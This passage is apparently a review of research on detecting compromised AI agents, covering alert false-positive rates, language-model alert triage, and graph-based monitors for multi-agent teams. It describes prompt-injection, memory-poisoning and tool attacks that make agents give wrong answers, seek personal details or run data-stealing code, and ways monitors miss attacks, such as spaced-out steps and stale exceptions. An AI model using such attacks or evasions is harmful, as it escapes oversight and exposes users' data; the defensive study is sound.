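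### Unusual behaviour is seldom malicious

The formula shows why the false positive rate has to be very low. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) offers an explanation of why such a low rate is so hard to achieve with anomaly detectors. The paper examines why companies rarely used machine learning to find intrusions despite years of research on it.

Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble past examples than at finding things that don't fit. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works only in a closed world, where the training data cover everything harmless that could happen. Real network traffic is too varied for that, so most of what the detector flags is harmless activity it hasn't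 seen before. Someone then has to work out by hand whether each alarm is an attack or merely unusual, a reflection of what Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. Errors also matter more here than in an online shop's book recommendations, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran several detectors on the Los Alamos login records. The staged intruder's logins looked much like the millions of legitimate logins by users to machines they hadn't used before. Baselines that flagged new contacts raised 32,000 alarms a day. When false alarms were limited to 100 a day, only one alert from one combination of methods found any of the intruder's activity.

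In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) took eight sets of alarms from one company network and four test networks, and ranked the alarms by how rarely their type occurred. This ranking did not separate real attacks from false alarms significantly better than chance. The result is only indirect evidence about contact baselines, because the study measured rare types of alarm rather than rare contacts.

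A narrow, regular task comes much closer to a closed world. This is the best reply to Sommer and Paxson, who themselves recommend keeping a detector's scope narrow. An invoice agent that uses four systems has few harmless ways to act unexpectedly. The tests that Axelsson reviewed give this some support. Methods that learned the short sequences of system calls made by nine Unix programs came close to the false positive rate he required, whereas detectors that modelled users' behaviour more broadly did not.

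Canale also found that narrow baselines could work well in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. Detectors held to a realistic limit on alarms had missed data thefts that appeared in only one log. Canale added baselines for how many rows each account read from each table at each hour of the day, and how much data each copying process moved. These caught 29 of the 39 thefts without adding a false alarm. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 thefts that involved copying data between sites.

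This success is limited because Canale wrote the baselines after seeing which thefts the other detectors had missed, whereas an operator would have to guess in advance which quantities matter. A regular task also doesn't make misbehaviour more common. Even for 2,000 invoice agents, the detector could raise only about one false alarm a day if half the alarms are to be right.

### What analysts mean by "false"

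*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for attacks, and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming.

The 99% in the title is one analyst's impression rather than a measurement. The analyst told the researchers, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Other estimates varied widely. One survey respondent said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

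The interviewees used "false positive" for two kinds of alarm. One is a false alarm, in which nothing relevant to security happened. The other is a benign trigger, in which the event the rule describes did happen, but for a legitimate reason. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java, and a tool that looks for them will raise an alarm each time it finds one. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

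In one of their examples, analysts spent time investigating a large outgoing connection from a client to a company it had not contacted before, then learned that the client had recently bought that company. Another team noticed that a client's traffic had stopped on a Friday, which turned out not to be a working day there.

Nearly all false alarms from a contact baseline will have benign causes like these. The agent did contact a new address, and that was unusual given its past contacts. A more accurate model of past contacts would not reveal that two companies had merged. To remove such alarms, the operator has to give the detector other information, such as lists of new suppliers, staff changes and planned software updates.

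Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools. One interviewee expected such tools to raise many false alarms because people don't do the same things every day. That objection applies less to an agent that only processes invoices. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts, mostly at security companies in Europe, so the results may not represent other industries.

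Analysts can also misjudge an alarm. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European security operations centre six cases built from the centre's own alarms, and asked them to decide whether each was a real security problem and explain why. The analysts decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain the cases well.

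Twelve people and six cases are too few for a reliable error rate. But if analysts recognised 83% of real attacks, a detector that caught 95% of bad windows would lead to action in only 79% of them.

### Adding exceptions

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to tell the detector to ignore a contact that has proved harmless. This can help a lot, because a few sources often cause many of the false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined a security operations centre with about 290,000 detection rules. Excluding rules the centre treated as purely informational, only 791 triggered during the study period, and a minority of those caused much of the unnecessary work.

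In Canale's simulated company, rules that combined several logs raised 4,310 false alarms a day. After a 12-hour trial, the software suppressed the rules that had often fired on harmless activity by particular people or machines. False alarms fell to 62 a day, and the detection rate fell from 69% to 60%.

False alarms may do more harm later, when the exceptions added to silence them hide real problems. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. Suppose the invoice agent sets off a false alarm by sending files to a newly acquired subsidiary, and an operator exempts the subsidiary's address. If the company later sells the subsidiary and nobody removes the exception, the agent could keep sending files to an outside firm without raising an alarm.

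### Grouping weak signals

Another approach is to add up unusual events, as UEBA products do. Canale's software gives each event a score s between 0 and 1 and discounts it if the rule behind it fires often:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here f is the number of times the rule fires per day. The software then updates the agent's risk r with

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Suppose an event has a score of 0.8. If its rule fires once a day, w is 0.73, so this one event passes the alarm threshold of 0.7. If the rule fires 90 times a day, w is only 0.08, and passing the threshold would take 15 such events in quick succession. This formula cut false alarms to 30 a day, from 290 with a much weaker discount, and the detection rate was 62% in both cases.

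The discount can also hide attacks. The simulated company normally installed little new software, so a program that nobody had run before was a useful warning sign. When Canale added 300 harmless new programs a day, the discount weakened this sign so much that the detection rate for attacks using new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. First contacts could also become a weak warning sign in a company whose research agents visit new websites all day, unless the operator counts first contacts separately for each type of agent.

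Software can also pass part of the risk along the edges of a graph, so that a suspicious event on an employee's laptop raises the risk of the accounts used on it. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, this raised the detection rate from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, such as office computers and data stores. For attacks within a single layer, the rate rose only from 63% to 66%. This suggests that grouping would be more useful for an attack that spreads through a team of agents than for one agent acting alone. Analysts also had more to read, because the software raised alarms about everything an attack had touched.

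### Scoring sequences

A series of steps can be suspicious even if each step is fairly ordinary. Hopper used this to keep false alarms to just under nine a day, but it looked for a specific sequence that an intruder would probably need. A general model of which event usually follows which does much worse. The one Canale tested caught 58% of attacks while raising 14,000 false alarms a day, but only 4% when limited to ten false alarms.

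Uetz and colleagues got better results by counting how many different types of alarm occurred on one machine within an hour. A faulty program tends to set off the same alarm repeatedly, whereas an attack with several steps sets off different ones. This count was the best single way to rank alarms in their tests, with an average AUC of 0.87.

Methods like this work best when the detector uses events from both before and after an alarm. With a one-hour window, that delays the ranking by half an hour, and a hijacked agent could send away an entire database in that time. Using only earlier events avoids the delay, but it made the combined ranking method 17% worse.

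An attacker can also avoid these detectors by spacing out the steps. In Canale's system, an agent's risk halves every six hours, so after a day only a sixteenth of it remains. A longer half-life would catch slower attacks, but when Canale lengthened it from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

### Ranking alarms under a daily budget

A daily alarm budget, such as Hopper's, keeps the workload fairly steady, but the team will miss any attack that ranks below the cut-off.

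If analysts read only the top-ranked alarms, how many genuine ones they miss depends on the ranking. In one of Uetz and colleagues' datasets, 44 of 9,186 alarms were genuine. The researchers ranked the alarms by combining five measures, including the variety of alarms and their severity, with weights tuned on the other datasets. The top 10% of the list contained 43 of the 44 genuine alarms. Ranking by severity alone would have missed about 15 of them. Even with the better ranking, analysts would have had to read about 21 alarms for each genuine one.

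If the number of false alarms allowed per day stays fixed, a system finds a smaller share of attacks as a company grows, because each attack has to stand out from more harmless activity. When Canale increased the simulated company's staff and traffic tenfold, the share of attacks that one of the better systems found within ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. The limit is also hard to meet exactly. When Canale set thresholds on some simulated companies and tested them on seven others, the better systems exceeded ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven.

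### Language models as a first reader

A language model can read each alarm with its supporting records and close the ones that look harmless. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* tested this in 2026 on small sets of alarms. GPT-5 correctly judged 98% of the alarms in a set where half were real. In another set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised four of five real attacks and 27 of 30 false alarms. Five attacks are too few to show how often a model misses one, and newer models may do better.

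Canale tested newer models, including Gemini 4, and counted the attacks that analysts would no longer see because the models had closed every alarm about them. The models cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to around three, but analysts would miss 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. If the same proportions held for the 2,000 agents, false alarms would fall from 480 to 48 a day, but the detection rate would drop from 95% to between 53% and 66%. Only a little over 1% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

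Researchers disagree about how well automated triage has worked. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two earlier systems, one that imitated analysts' decisions and one that ranked alarms, and says they reduced the workload while missing few attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) says that automated methods have not reliably reduced both missed attacks and unnecessary escalations. Canale's first results fit the more pessimistic view.

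Results improved when Canale restricted which alarms the model could close. The riskiest alarms went straight to analysts, and the model could close another alarm only if it reported at least 90% confidence that the alarm was harmless. Over three simulated periods, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without dismissing any of the 127 detected attacks, though 102 of those would have reached analysts regardless of the model's assessment. In three further periods, it dismissed four of 128 detected attacks.

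These simulations contained about 49 attacks a day in a company of 200 people, far more than a real company would expect, so the share of correct alarms would be much lower in practice. The system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types that existed when Canale tuned the rules, but only 14 of 81 of the types added later. No language model could have caught the missed attacks, because they raised no alarm for it to read.

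## How do the detectors built for teams of AI agents work?

Since 2025, researchers have built several detectors for teams of AI agents that work on a question together. These detectors treat the team as a graph, but they judge an agent mainly by what it writes. In most tests, the researchers decided beforehand which agents could write to each other, so a compromised agent could not contact anyone new.

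### Eight agents, three of them compromised

Most of the tests follow a design from *G-Safeguard* (2025), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. A team of agents receives a question, such as a multiple-choice question that tests common sense, and each agent writes a first reply. In each of three further rounds, every agent reads the latest replies from the agents linked to it and writes a new one. The answer that most agents support becomes the team's answer.

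The researchers choose which agents are linked. In a chain, each agent passes its reply to the next. In a star, a central agent exchanges replies with all the others, which are not linked to each other. The other two layouts are a tree and a random network.

The researchers then attack some of the agents in one of three ways. In a prompt injection, they change an agent's instructions so that it argues for a wrong answer. In a memory attack, they insert false statements into an agent's memory. In a tool attack, they use hidden instructions to try to make agents call a tool the attacker has chosen, for instance to find someone's personal details.

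In the detector's graph, every node is an agent and every edge is a message channel. A language model turns each reply into an embedding, and a second model uses the embeddings and the edges to score each agent. Software then cuts the edges of the highest-scoring agents, so their teammates no longer read their replies.

In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used eight agents and three attacks, which they say follows the earlier papers. About 38% of the agents were bad, so if a detector flagged three at random, each flag would have a 38% chance of being right. By contrast, one hourly window in 48,000 was bad in the earlier example of a company with 2,000 agents.

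The papers measure damage by the attack success rate, which Wang and colleagues define as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. The rate therefore includes ordinary mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain answered common-sense questions, it was already 29% before they had read each other's replies, and it rose to 46% after three rounds.

### G-Safeguard learns from labelled attacks

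G-Safeguard gives each agent an embedding of its latest reply and its earlier replies in the same conversation. It also gives each link an embedding of the messages that have passed along it. A graph neural network then updates each agent's embedding several times:

hᵢ ← COMB(hᵢ, AGGR ψ(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ))

Here hᵢ is the embedding of agent i, hⱼ is the embedding of a neighbour (an agent whose replies agent i reads), and eᵢⱼ is the embedding of the link between them. The function ψ combines the neighbour's embedding with the link's, AGGR merges the results for all the neighbours, and COMB merges AGGR's output with agent i's own embedding. After two updates, an agent's embedding also reflects replies from agents two links away. A last step turns the agent's embedding into a probability p that someone has compromised the agent.

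The network learns from runs in which the researchers know which agents they attacked. For each agent, it estimates the probability p that the agent is compromised. Its error is −log p if the agent is compromised and −log(1 − p) if it is honest. For a compromised agent, the error is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average error.

To get training data, Wang and colleagues generated layouts with 20% to 100% of the possible links and combined them with questions. Teams of GPT-4o-mini agents then worked through 800 samples drawn from these combinations. In use, G-Safeguard scores the team after every round and cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

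For the GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain, this lowered the attack success rate after three rounds from 46% to 27.5%, slightly below the rate for their first replies. For randomly linked DeepSeek-V3 agents, the rate fell from 76% to 32%. A detector trained on teams of eight also worked on larger teams, lowering the rate from 51% to 12% with 65 agents.

In all four layouts, tool attacks on agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it. In the star layout, the success rate rose from 17% to 25%. All the models in these tests date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently to the same attacks.

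G-Safeguard also acts late. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that by the time it identifies an attacker, the attack has affected some of the other agents. This delay matters more when an agent sends data to a stranger, because the data can't be recovered, whereas a wrong answer can be corrected in the next round.

### BlindGuard learns from normal runs

An operator rarely has a collection of labelled attacks, and the next attack may be of a new kind. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained a detector only on runs without attacks. It starts with three embeddings for each agent i:

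- its own reply, xᵢ
- its neighbours' replies, nᵢ = Σⱼ Âᵢⱼ xⱼ
- the whole team's replies, g = (1/N) Σₖ xₖ

The weight Âᵢⱼ is zero if agent i does not read agent j, and otherwise depends on how many links the agents have. N is the number of agents. A small neural network turns the three embeddings into one list of numbers, zᵢ. The team's average g is the same for every agent, so it can't distinguish agents by itself, but the network can compare each reply with it.

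The training runs contain no bad agents, so BlindGuard creates artificial ones. It picks some of the agents at random and adds noise to the embeddings of their replies:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + α ‖xᵢ‖ u

The double bars mean the length of the embedding, u is a random vector of length 1, and α sets the amount of noise. Miao and colleagues use an α of 0.8, so the noise is 80% as long as the embedding. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so a random vector is nearly always close to perpendicular to it. The cosine between the original and corrupted embeddings is therefore about 1/√(1 + 0.8²), or 0.78.

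This noise imitates an attack only crudely, because a corrupted embedding may not correspond to any sentence an agent could write. Miao and colleagues say the noise takes meaning into account, but their formula makes every direction equally likely. The amount of noise, set by α, also affects the results. In one test, the AUC was 0.75 with α at 0.8, but 0.52 with α at 0.03 and 0.63 with α at 10.

BlindGuard then uses contrastive training, which moves similar items closer together and different items further apart. For two agents i and j that are both normal or both corrupted, the error is

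−log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine between zᵢ and zⱼ, k runs over the agents of the opposite kind, and τ controls how sharply the error reacts to differences. Suppose two normal agents have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to three corrupted agents. With τ at 0.5, the error for the pair is 0.64. If training lowers the similarity to the corrupted agents to −0.5, the error falls to 0.17. Miao and colleagues preferred this to an ordinary classifier, which might learn to recognise the artificial noise and then miss real attacks.

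In use, the anomaly score of agent i is its average similarity to the team, with the sign reversed:

score(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Suppose a team has five honest agents and three compromised ones. The similarity is 0.9 between any two honest agents, 0.5 between any two compromised agents, and 0.3 between an honest agent and a compromised one. Each agent's similarity to itself is 1. An honest agent scores −(1 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3)/8, or −0.69. A compromised agent scores −(1 + 2 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3)/8, or −0.44. The compromised agents have the highest scores, so BlindGuard flags them and cuts their links.

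### How well does BlindGuard work?

Miao and colleagues compromised three agents in each team and flagged the three with the highest scores. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across the four layouts for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. G-Safeguard was trained on labelled examples of the attacks, so Miao and colleagues treat its results as an upper limit.

| Attack | BlindGuard | G-Safeguard |
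|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 0.75–0.86 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Prompt injection, exam questions | 0.84–0.86 | 0.99 |
| Prompt injection, school mathematics | 0.60–0.76 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Tool attack | 0.80–0.94 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Memory attack, poisoned documents | 0.77–0.89 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Memory attack, common-sense questions | 0.73–0.76 | 0.94–0.96 |

Three general-purpose graph detectors mostly did worse than BlindGuard, but one of them, DOMINANT, beat it on tool attacks in three of the four layouts.

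The published AUC values appear to be calculated from the three flags rather than from the full ranking. If so, the AUC for a team of eight is 1.00 when all three flags are correct, 0.73 when two are, 0.47 when one is and 0.20 when none is. An average of 0.80 then means BlindGuard catches an average of 2.25 of the three compromised agents and flags 0.75 of the five honest ones, which is a detection rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 15%. At these rates, the company with 2,000 agents would get about 7,200 false alarms a day, and one alarm in 9,600 would be correct.

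BlindGuard has an advantage over G-Safeguard when the attack is new. Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt injections and tested both detectors on memory attacks. G-Safeguard's AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, while BlindGuard's was between 0.73 and 0.79. By the same calculation, G-Safeguard caught about 1.5 of the three compromised agents and BlindGuard a little over 2, while flagging agents at random would catch 1.1. The test covered only one change of attack on one set of questions, and an operator could train G-Safeguard on several kinds of attack.

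An operator also wouldn't know how many agents to flag. Miao and colleagues tried a fixed threshold instead of flagging three agents, and the results varied. When the agents were connected in a chain, prompt injections succeeded 22% of the time with the threshold and 24% with three agents flagged. When they were connected in a star, memory attacks succeeded 16% of the time with the threshold and 9% with three agents flagged.

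False alarms did little harm in these tests. When there was no attack, the teams answered 90% of common-sense questions correctly with no defence and between 88% and 90% with BlindGuard. But several agents were answering the same question, so the team could lose a few without much effect. In a team where one agent reads invoices and another enters payments, cutting off either would stop the work.

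A low attack success rate does not prove that the detector found the right agent, because a false alarm can also lower the rate. In one star-shaped team, BlindGuard wrongly flagged the harmless agent at the centre. The attack then stopped spreading, because the outer agents could reach each other only through the centre.

To test how much the trained network adds, Miao and colleagues also applied the score formula directly to the original embeddings, with no training and no links. On memory attacks, this simple method had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.75, on average 0.02 lower than BlindGuard's. On prompt injections, its AUC averaged 0.09 lower, although it beat BlindGuard in the random layout. Much of BlindGuard's success therefore comes from finding the reply that differs most from the others.

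This also explains its mistakes. On a question about how likely a boy was to have to hand in his homework, BlindGuard missed compromised agents that stayed on the subject and raised plausible doubts, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework. It flagged honest agents that set out their calculations differently or made an extra assumption.

### XG-Guard looks at single words

XG-Guard, the detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, makes an embedding of each whole reply and of each word or part of a word, because a few harmful words barely change the embedding of a whole reply. It averages the team's embeddings to find the theme of the conversation and scores each agent by its distance from that theme.

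It calculates one score from whole replies and another from words, puts both on the same scale, and combines them:

score = s_reply + c × s_word

The weight c is the covariance of the two scores, which is positive if they tend to rank the same agents highly and negative if they disagree. A few very unusual words can pull the team's average towards the attackers, and the word score may then flag the honest agents instead. A negative c reverses the word score. When the researchers replaced this formula with a plain average, the AUC on tool attacks fell from about 0.99 to 0.48, no better than chance.

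In training, XG-Guard learns to match agents with the theme of their own conversation rather than the theme of another chosen at random, which in effect teaches it to recognise off-topic replies.

XG-Guard's AUC ranged from 0.87 to nearly 1.00. The largest gain was on mathematics questions, where it reached at least 0.97 and BlindGuard reached at most 0.74 in the same tests. XG-Guard can also show which words raised the score. In the published examples, it highlighted phrases such as "find the personal details", but sometimes also punctuation marks.

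### GUARDIAN and SAIGuard follow how a message spreads

*GUARDIAN*, a 2025 paper by Zhou, Wang and Yang, represents a team's collaboration as a series of graphs, one for each step, so that the detector can follow an error as it passes from agent to agent. The series covers a single collaboration rather than weeks of an agent's work.

SAIGuard tries to stop a harmful message before any agent reads it. For each agent, it makes an embedding of the agent's role, memory, tools and past exchanges. Before a message arrives, SAIGuard adds the message's embedding to the recipient's and passes the result through a two-layer graph neural network. Each layer represents one round of conversation, so the network estimates how the message would affect agents up to two links away.

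Like an autoencoder, SAIGuard then tries to rebuild the resulting state of every agent and of the whole team, having learned only from runs without attacks. It raises an alarm if the error for the team or for any agent exceeds

median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) come from the errors in normal runs. SAIGuard then blocks the message without cutting off the agent, or asks the sender to write it again if someone altered it on the way.

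In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues attacked one agent in a team of six and compared the agents' states with those in a normal run. No agent's state changed by more than 3%, but the combined state changed by 52%, which suggests looking at the team as a whole. The contrast may partly reflect how they combined the states, because a relative change looks large if the original total is small.

Across four kinds of attack, the average attack success rate was 35% with no defence, 17% with XG-Guard and 5% with SAIGuard. The teams' accuracy was 64%, 80% and 90% respectively. These differences reflect what each system does after detecting an attack as well as how well it detects one, because XG-Guard removes agents after they have replied, while SAIGuard keeps all eight agents running and replaces the bad messages.

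Shi and colleagues also measured detection separately, using the memory attack with poisoned documents. SAIGuard's precision was 98.4%, and it caught 99.0% of the harmful messages. Without the simulated spread through the links, its precision was 95.2% and it caught 96.7%, so most of the detection did not depend on the simulation. If three in eight messages were harmful, a precision of 98.4% corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1%. That is excellent for this test, but the same rate gave the company with 2,000 agents 480 false alarms a day.

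### SentinelAgent checks paths and content

SentinelAgent, a monitor from He and colleagues (whose email assistant appeared earlier), instead compares what a team of agents does with a library of suspicious paths.

SentinelAgent first checks each node and edge for harmful content. One language model looks for manipulated prompts and false tool calls, and another looks for instructions planted in the messages between nodes. The monitor then looks for paths that match the library. It rechecks the content along any matching path with a stricter setting. If the content still looks normal, the monitor passes the case to a person, because an unusual path alone might be harmless.

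The second test case was Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents built by Microsoft. An orchestrator assigns work to three agents that handle files, browse the web and run code, and all of them share a record of the task. In the attack, a request for a summary contained hidden code for stealing data. The orchestrator passed the code on without checking it enough, and the agent that runs code executed it. SentinelAgent traced the attack from the request to the code.

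He et al. evaluated the monitor on two case studies. These can show that the monitor can catch such attacks, but they can't establish a detection rate or a false positive rate. He et al. also wrote both the attacks and the library of suspicious paths, so the attacks were easier to catch than a stranger's would be.

### Contact histories remain untested

None of the five detectors in the table below compares an agent's contacts with a record of its own past contacts.

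| Detector | Who sets the links in the test | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | The researchers | Labelled attacks in training runs |
| BlindGuard | The researchers | Teammates' replies in the same run |
| XG-Guard | The researchers | The theme of the same conversation |
| SAIGuard | The researchers | Normal runs of similar teams |
| SentinelAgent | The agents, within the system's design | Paths and abuses inferred from the design |

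In the first four, an attack changes what an agent writes but not whom it can write to, so a normal run and an attacked run with the same layout have the same links. If the researchers placed the compromised agents at random, a detector that used only the links would have an AUC of 0.5. Shi and colleagues' fourth kind of attack, in which someone hijacks the communication between two agents, also leaves the links unchanged, because it replaces the text of a message on an existing link.

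The nodes in these four graphs are all agents, so a tool call appears only as words in an agent's reply. The detectors find the call, if at all, because those words are unusual. If the graphs had also included tools as nodes, tool attacks could have tested whether the detectors notice a new contact, because a compromised agent may call a tool that it doesn't normally use.

The links do affect some of the results. BlindGuard averages the replies of an agent's neighbours, and its AUC on mathematics questions varied by 0.16 between layouts. But in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, a version of XG-Guard that used only whole replies had AUCs that varied by less than 0.004 between layouts on each of the six sets of tests, even though its calculations included the links. This would make sense if the detector scored the first replies, which the agents write before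 reading one another's.

The detectors also use little of any agent's history. G-Safeguard uses only earlier rounds of the same conversation. BlindGuard's training produces one formula for all agents, not a baseline for each. SAIGuard comes closest to the baselines described earlier, because it learns what normal runs look like and sets its threshold from them. It includes past exchanges in each agent's state, but no agent in the tests had weeks of regular contacts to depart from.

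Comparing agents with their teammates works only while most of them are honest. If five of the eight agents in the BlindGuard example were compromised and wrote similar replies, the three honest agents would have the highest scores, and the software would cut them off.

SentinelAgent is the partial exception, because its graph records contacts that the agents actually make. In the Magentic-One attack, the path went from the code tool to another agent's tool, a step that is in none of the normal paths He and colleagues list. A contact baseline should catch this kind of change. But they derived the normal paths from the system's design, so the case doesn't show how often a baseline learned from past records would flag a harmless new path. Researchers would need agents that choose their own contacts, and weeks of records from before an attack, to measure that.

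## Does the graph help once detectors are tested independently?

A researcher can test whether links help by running the same detector on the same cases with and without the links. If both versions do equally well, the graph adds nothing, even if their scores are high.

Miao and colleagues ran a similar test on BlindGuard, which compares each agent's reply with its neighbours' replies and with the average of the whole team. On memory attacks with poisoned documents, BlindGuard got worse when they removed either comparison, and much worse when they removed both. They explain that colluding attackers can look consistent with their neighbours and still differ from the rest of the team. However, only the neighbour comparison uses the links between agents, since a detector could calculate the team average from the messages alone. The result also covers only one kind of attack and comes from the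 people who designed the detector.

In 2026, two research groups that had not developed the detectors for agent teams tested versions of some of them alongside generic methods. Using the links between agents barely improved detection on software-repair tasks and improved it slightly on customer-service tasks. On a third kind of task, the most accurate detector used no graph.

### Failed runs and the links between their steps

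*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could tell failed attempts at a task (runs) from successful ones. It used 376 runs by agents that repair software, half of them failures, and 660 by agents that serve airline and shop customers, 363 of them failures.

In their graph, each node is a step in the run, and an edge joins a step to an earlier one it depends on. If the invoice agent entered a payment using bank details it had looked up three steps earlier, an edge would join those two steps. The researchers measured the density and shape of these dependencies, adjusting for the length of the run. They then compared models that used these measurements with models that used only the run's length and similar counts. They trained each model on some of the labelled runs and tested it on the others.

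| Runs | How the model treats size | AUC without links | AUC with links | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Linear | 0.655 | 0.803 | +0.147 |
| Software repair | Flexible | 0.824 | 0.818 | −0.005 |
| Customer service | Linear | 0.616 | 0.662 | +0.046 |
| Customer service | Flexible | 0.629 | 0.674 | +0.045 |

The differences were calculated from unrounded scores. On software repair, the links seem very valuable in the linear comparison but useless in the flexible one, even though both use the same runs and links.

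### How run length can look like a graph signal

The failed software-repair runs tend to be shorter than the successful ones, so length alone helps to predict failure. In a linear model, each extra step changes the risk in the same direction and by the same amount. The flexible model uses a spline, a smooth curve that lets the effect of an extra step vary with the length of the run.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose there are 300 runs, each one of three lengths, and all runs of the same length have the same number of dependencies per step. The dependencies then add no information beyond the run's length.

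| Length | Runs | Failed | Dependencies per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 100 | 90 | 0.5 |
| 30 steps | 100 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 60 steps | 100 | 40 | 1.0 |

1. A linear model sees that short runs fail most often and concludes that risk falls steadily with length. It wrongly ranks the 60-step runs as the safest, and its AUC is 0.72.
2. The researcher adds dependencies per step. The 30-step runs have the most, so the model can now rank them as the safest. The AUC rises to 0.81.
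3. The researcher goes back to length alone but lets the model use a curve. It learns that risk falls and then rises again, and the AUC is 0.81 without any links.
4. Adding dependencies to the curve leaves the AUC at 0.81.

A researcher who stopped at the second step would credit the graph with a gain of 0.09, even though the dependencies had only made up for a poor model of length. If length is the only measurement, this can happen only when the curve changes direction, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. When the model also uses other counts, a curve that bends without changing direction can be enough.

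The software-repair results follow the same pattern. A curved model using size alone did slightly better than the linear model with dependencies. The 95% interval for the difference of −0.005 runs from −0.026 to +0.015, so a small benefit is still possible, but one of 0.147 is very unlikely. Boosted decision trees, which can also fit curves, gained 0.039 from the dependencies. Zhao and colleagues chose the flexible comparison after seeing the linear results, and they call it exploratory. Still, the new result weakens their own case, because Zhao had introduced the dependency measurements in an earlier paper, *GRADE*, using the linear comparison.

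GAAN, a graph detector that learns without labels, had an average AUC of 0.774 on all the software-repair runs. The average fell to 0.652 on pairs of failed and successful runs whose graphs had the same number of nodes, so much of its apparent ability to detect failures probably came from graph size. There were only 262 such pairs, though, and the result varied a lot with the detector's random starting values.

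Another part of the benchmark contained a simpler shortcut. Detectors had to read an agent's list of tools before it started work and flag those its task didn't need. In one of the six sources of data, the needed tool always came first, so a rule that flagged every tool but the first found all 510 unnecessary tools without a mistake and without looking at what any tool did. Across all six sources, flagging every tool was right 43% of the time, while a language model was right about 59% of the tools it flagged and found 84% of the unnecessary ones.

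### Where links helped, and when

On customer service, the modest gain of about 0.045 remained with the flexible model, perhaps because length predicts little there. With that model, the chance of ranking a random failed run above a random successful one rose from 63% to 67%, and the interval for the gain is 0.008 to 0.083. Four models attempted each of the 165 tasks, and the researchers split the data by run, so a detector could learn from one attempt at a task and then score another. The gain may be different on unfamiliar tasks.

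The gain from links also came too late to be much use in stopping a run. When the researchers cut off each customer-service run after a quarter or half of its steps, links changed the AUC by less than 0.003. The gain was 0.019 after three quarters of the steps and 0.045 at the end.

On software repair, size alone gave an AUC of 0.794 after a quarter of the run, and adding links raised it by 0.005. But the size of the first quarter indicates the length of the whole run. Someone watching a live agent wouldn't know when a quarter of the run had passed, so an early-warning system could not rely on that signal.

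Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more sets of runs. On 600 other software-repair runs, links added 0.006 with the flexible model, and the interval included zero. On 128 runs from ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, links added 0.055, with an interval from just above zero to 0.115. Across all four sets, the gain was close to zero on the two software-repair sets and about 0.05 on the other two.

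### Detectors built for agents against generic ones

The same researchers adapted GUARDIAN, which tracks how errors spread through a team, to these runs. On software repair, it reached an AUC of 0.767. ECOD, a generic detector that flags measurements at the extremes of their usual range, reached 0.765 without using links. On customer service, GUARDIAN reached 0.542 and ECOD 0.555, both only slightly better than chance.

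This comparison is weaker evidence against GUARDIAN than it looks. The adapted version rebuilds each node's attributes but no longer rebuilds the links, so it leaves out much of what a graph could contribute. ECOD was also the best of six generic detectors. The other five had AUCs from 0.319 to 0.625 on software repair, and an operator without labelled failures would have had no obvious reason to choose ECOD.

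G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled cases, had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.83 on software repair, depending on how the researchers averaged its results. A linear model with a full set of hand-built measurements and the flexible model that used only size both scored about the same. On customer service, G-Safeguard scored 0.626 and the linear model 0.665. Unlike the original, this version of G-Safeguard used the structure of the run instead of embeddings of what the agents wrote, and it judged whole runs instead of looking for a bad agent.

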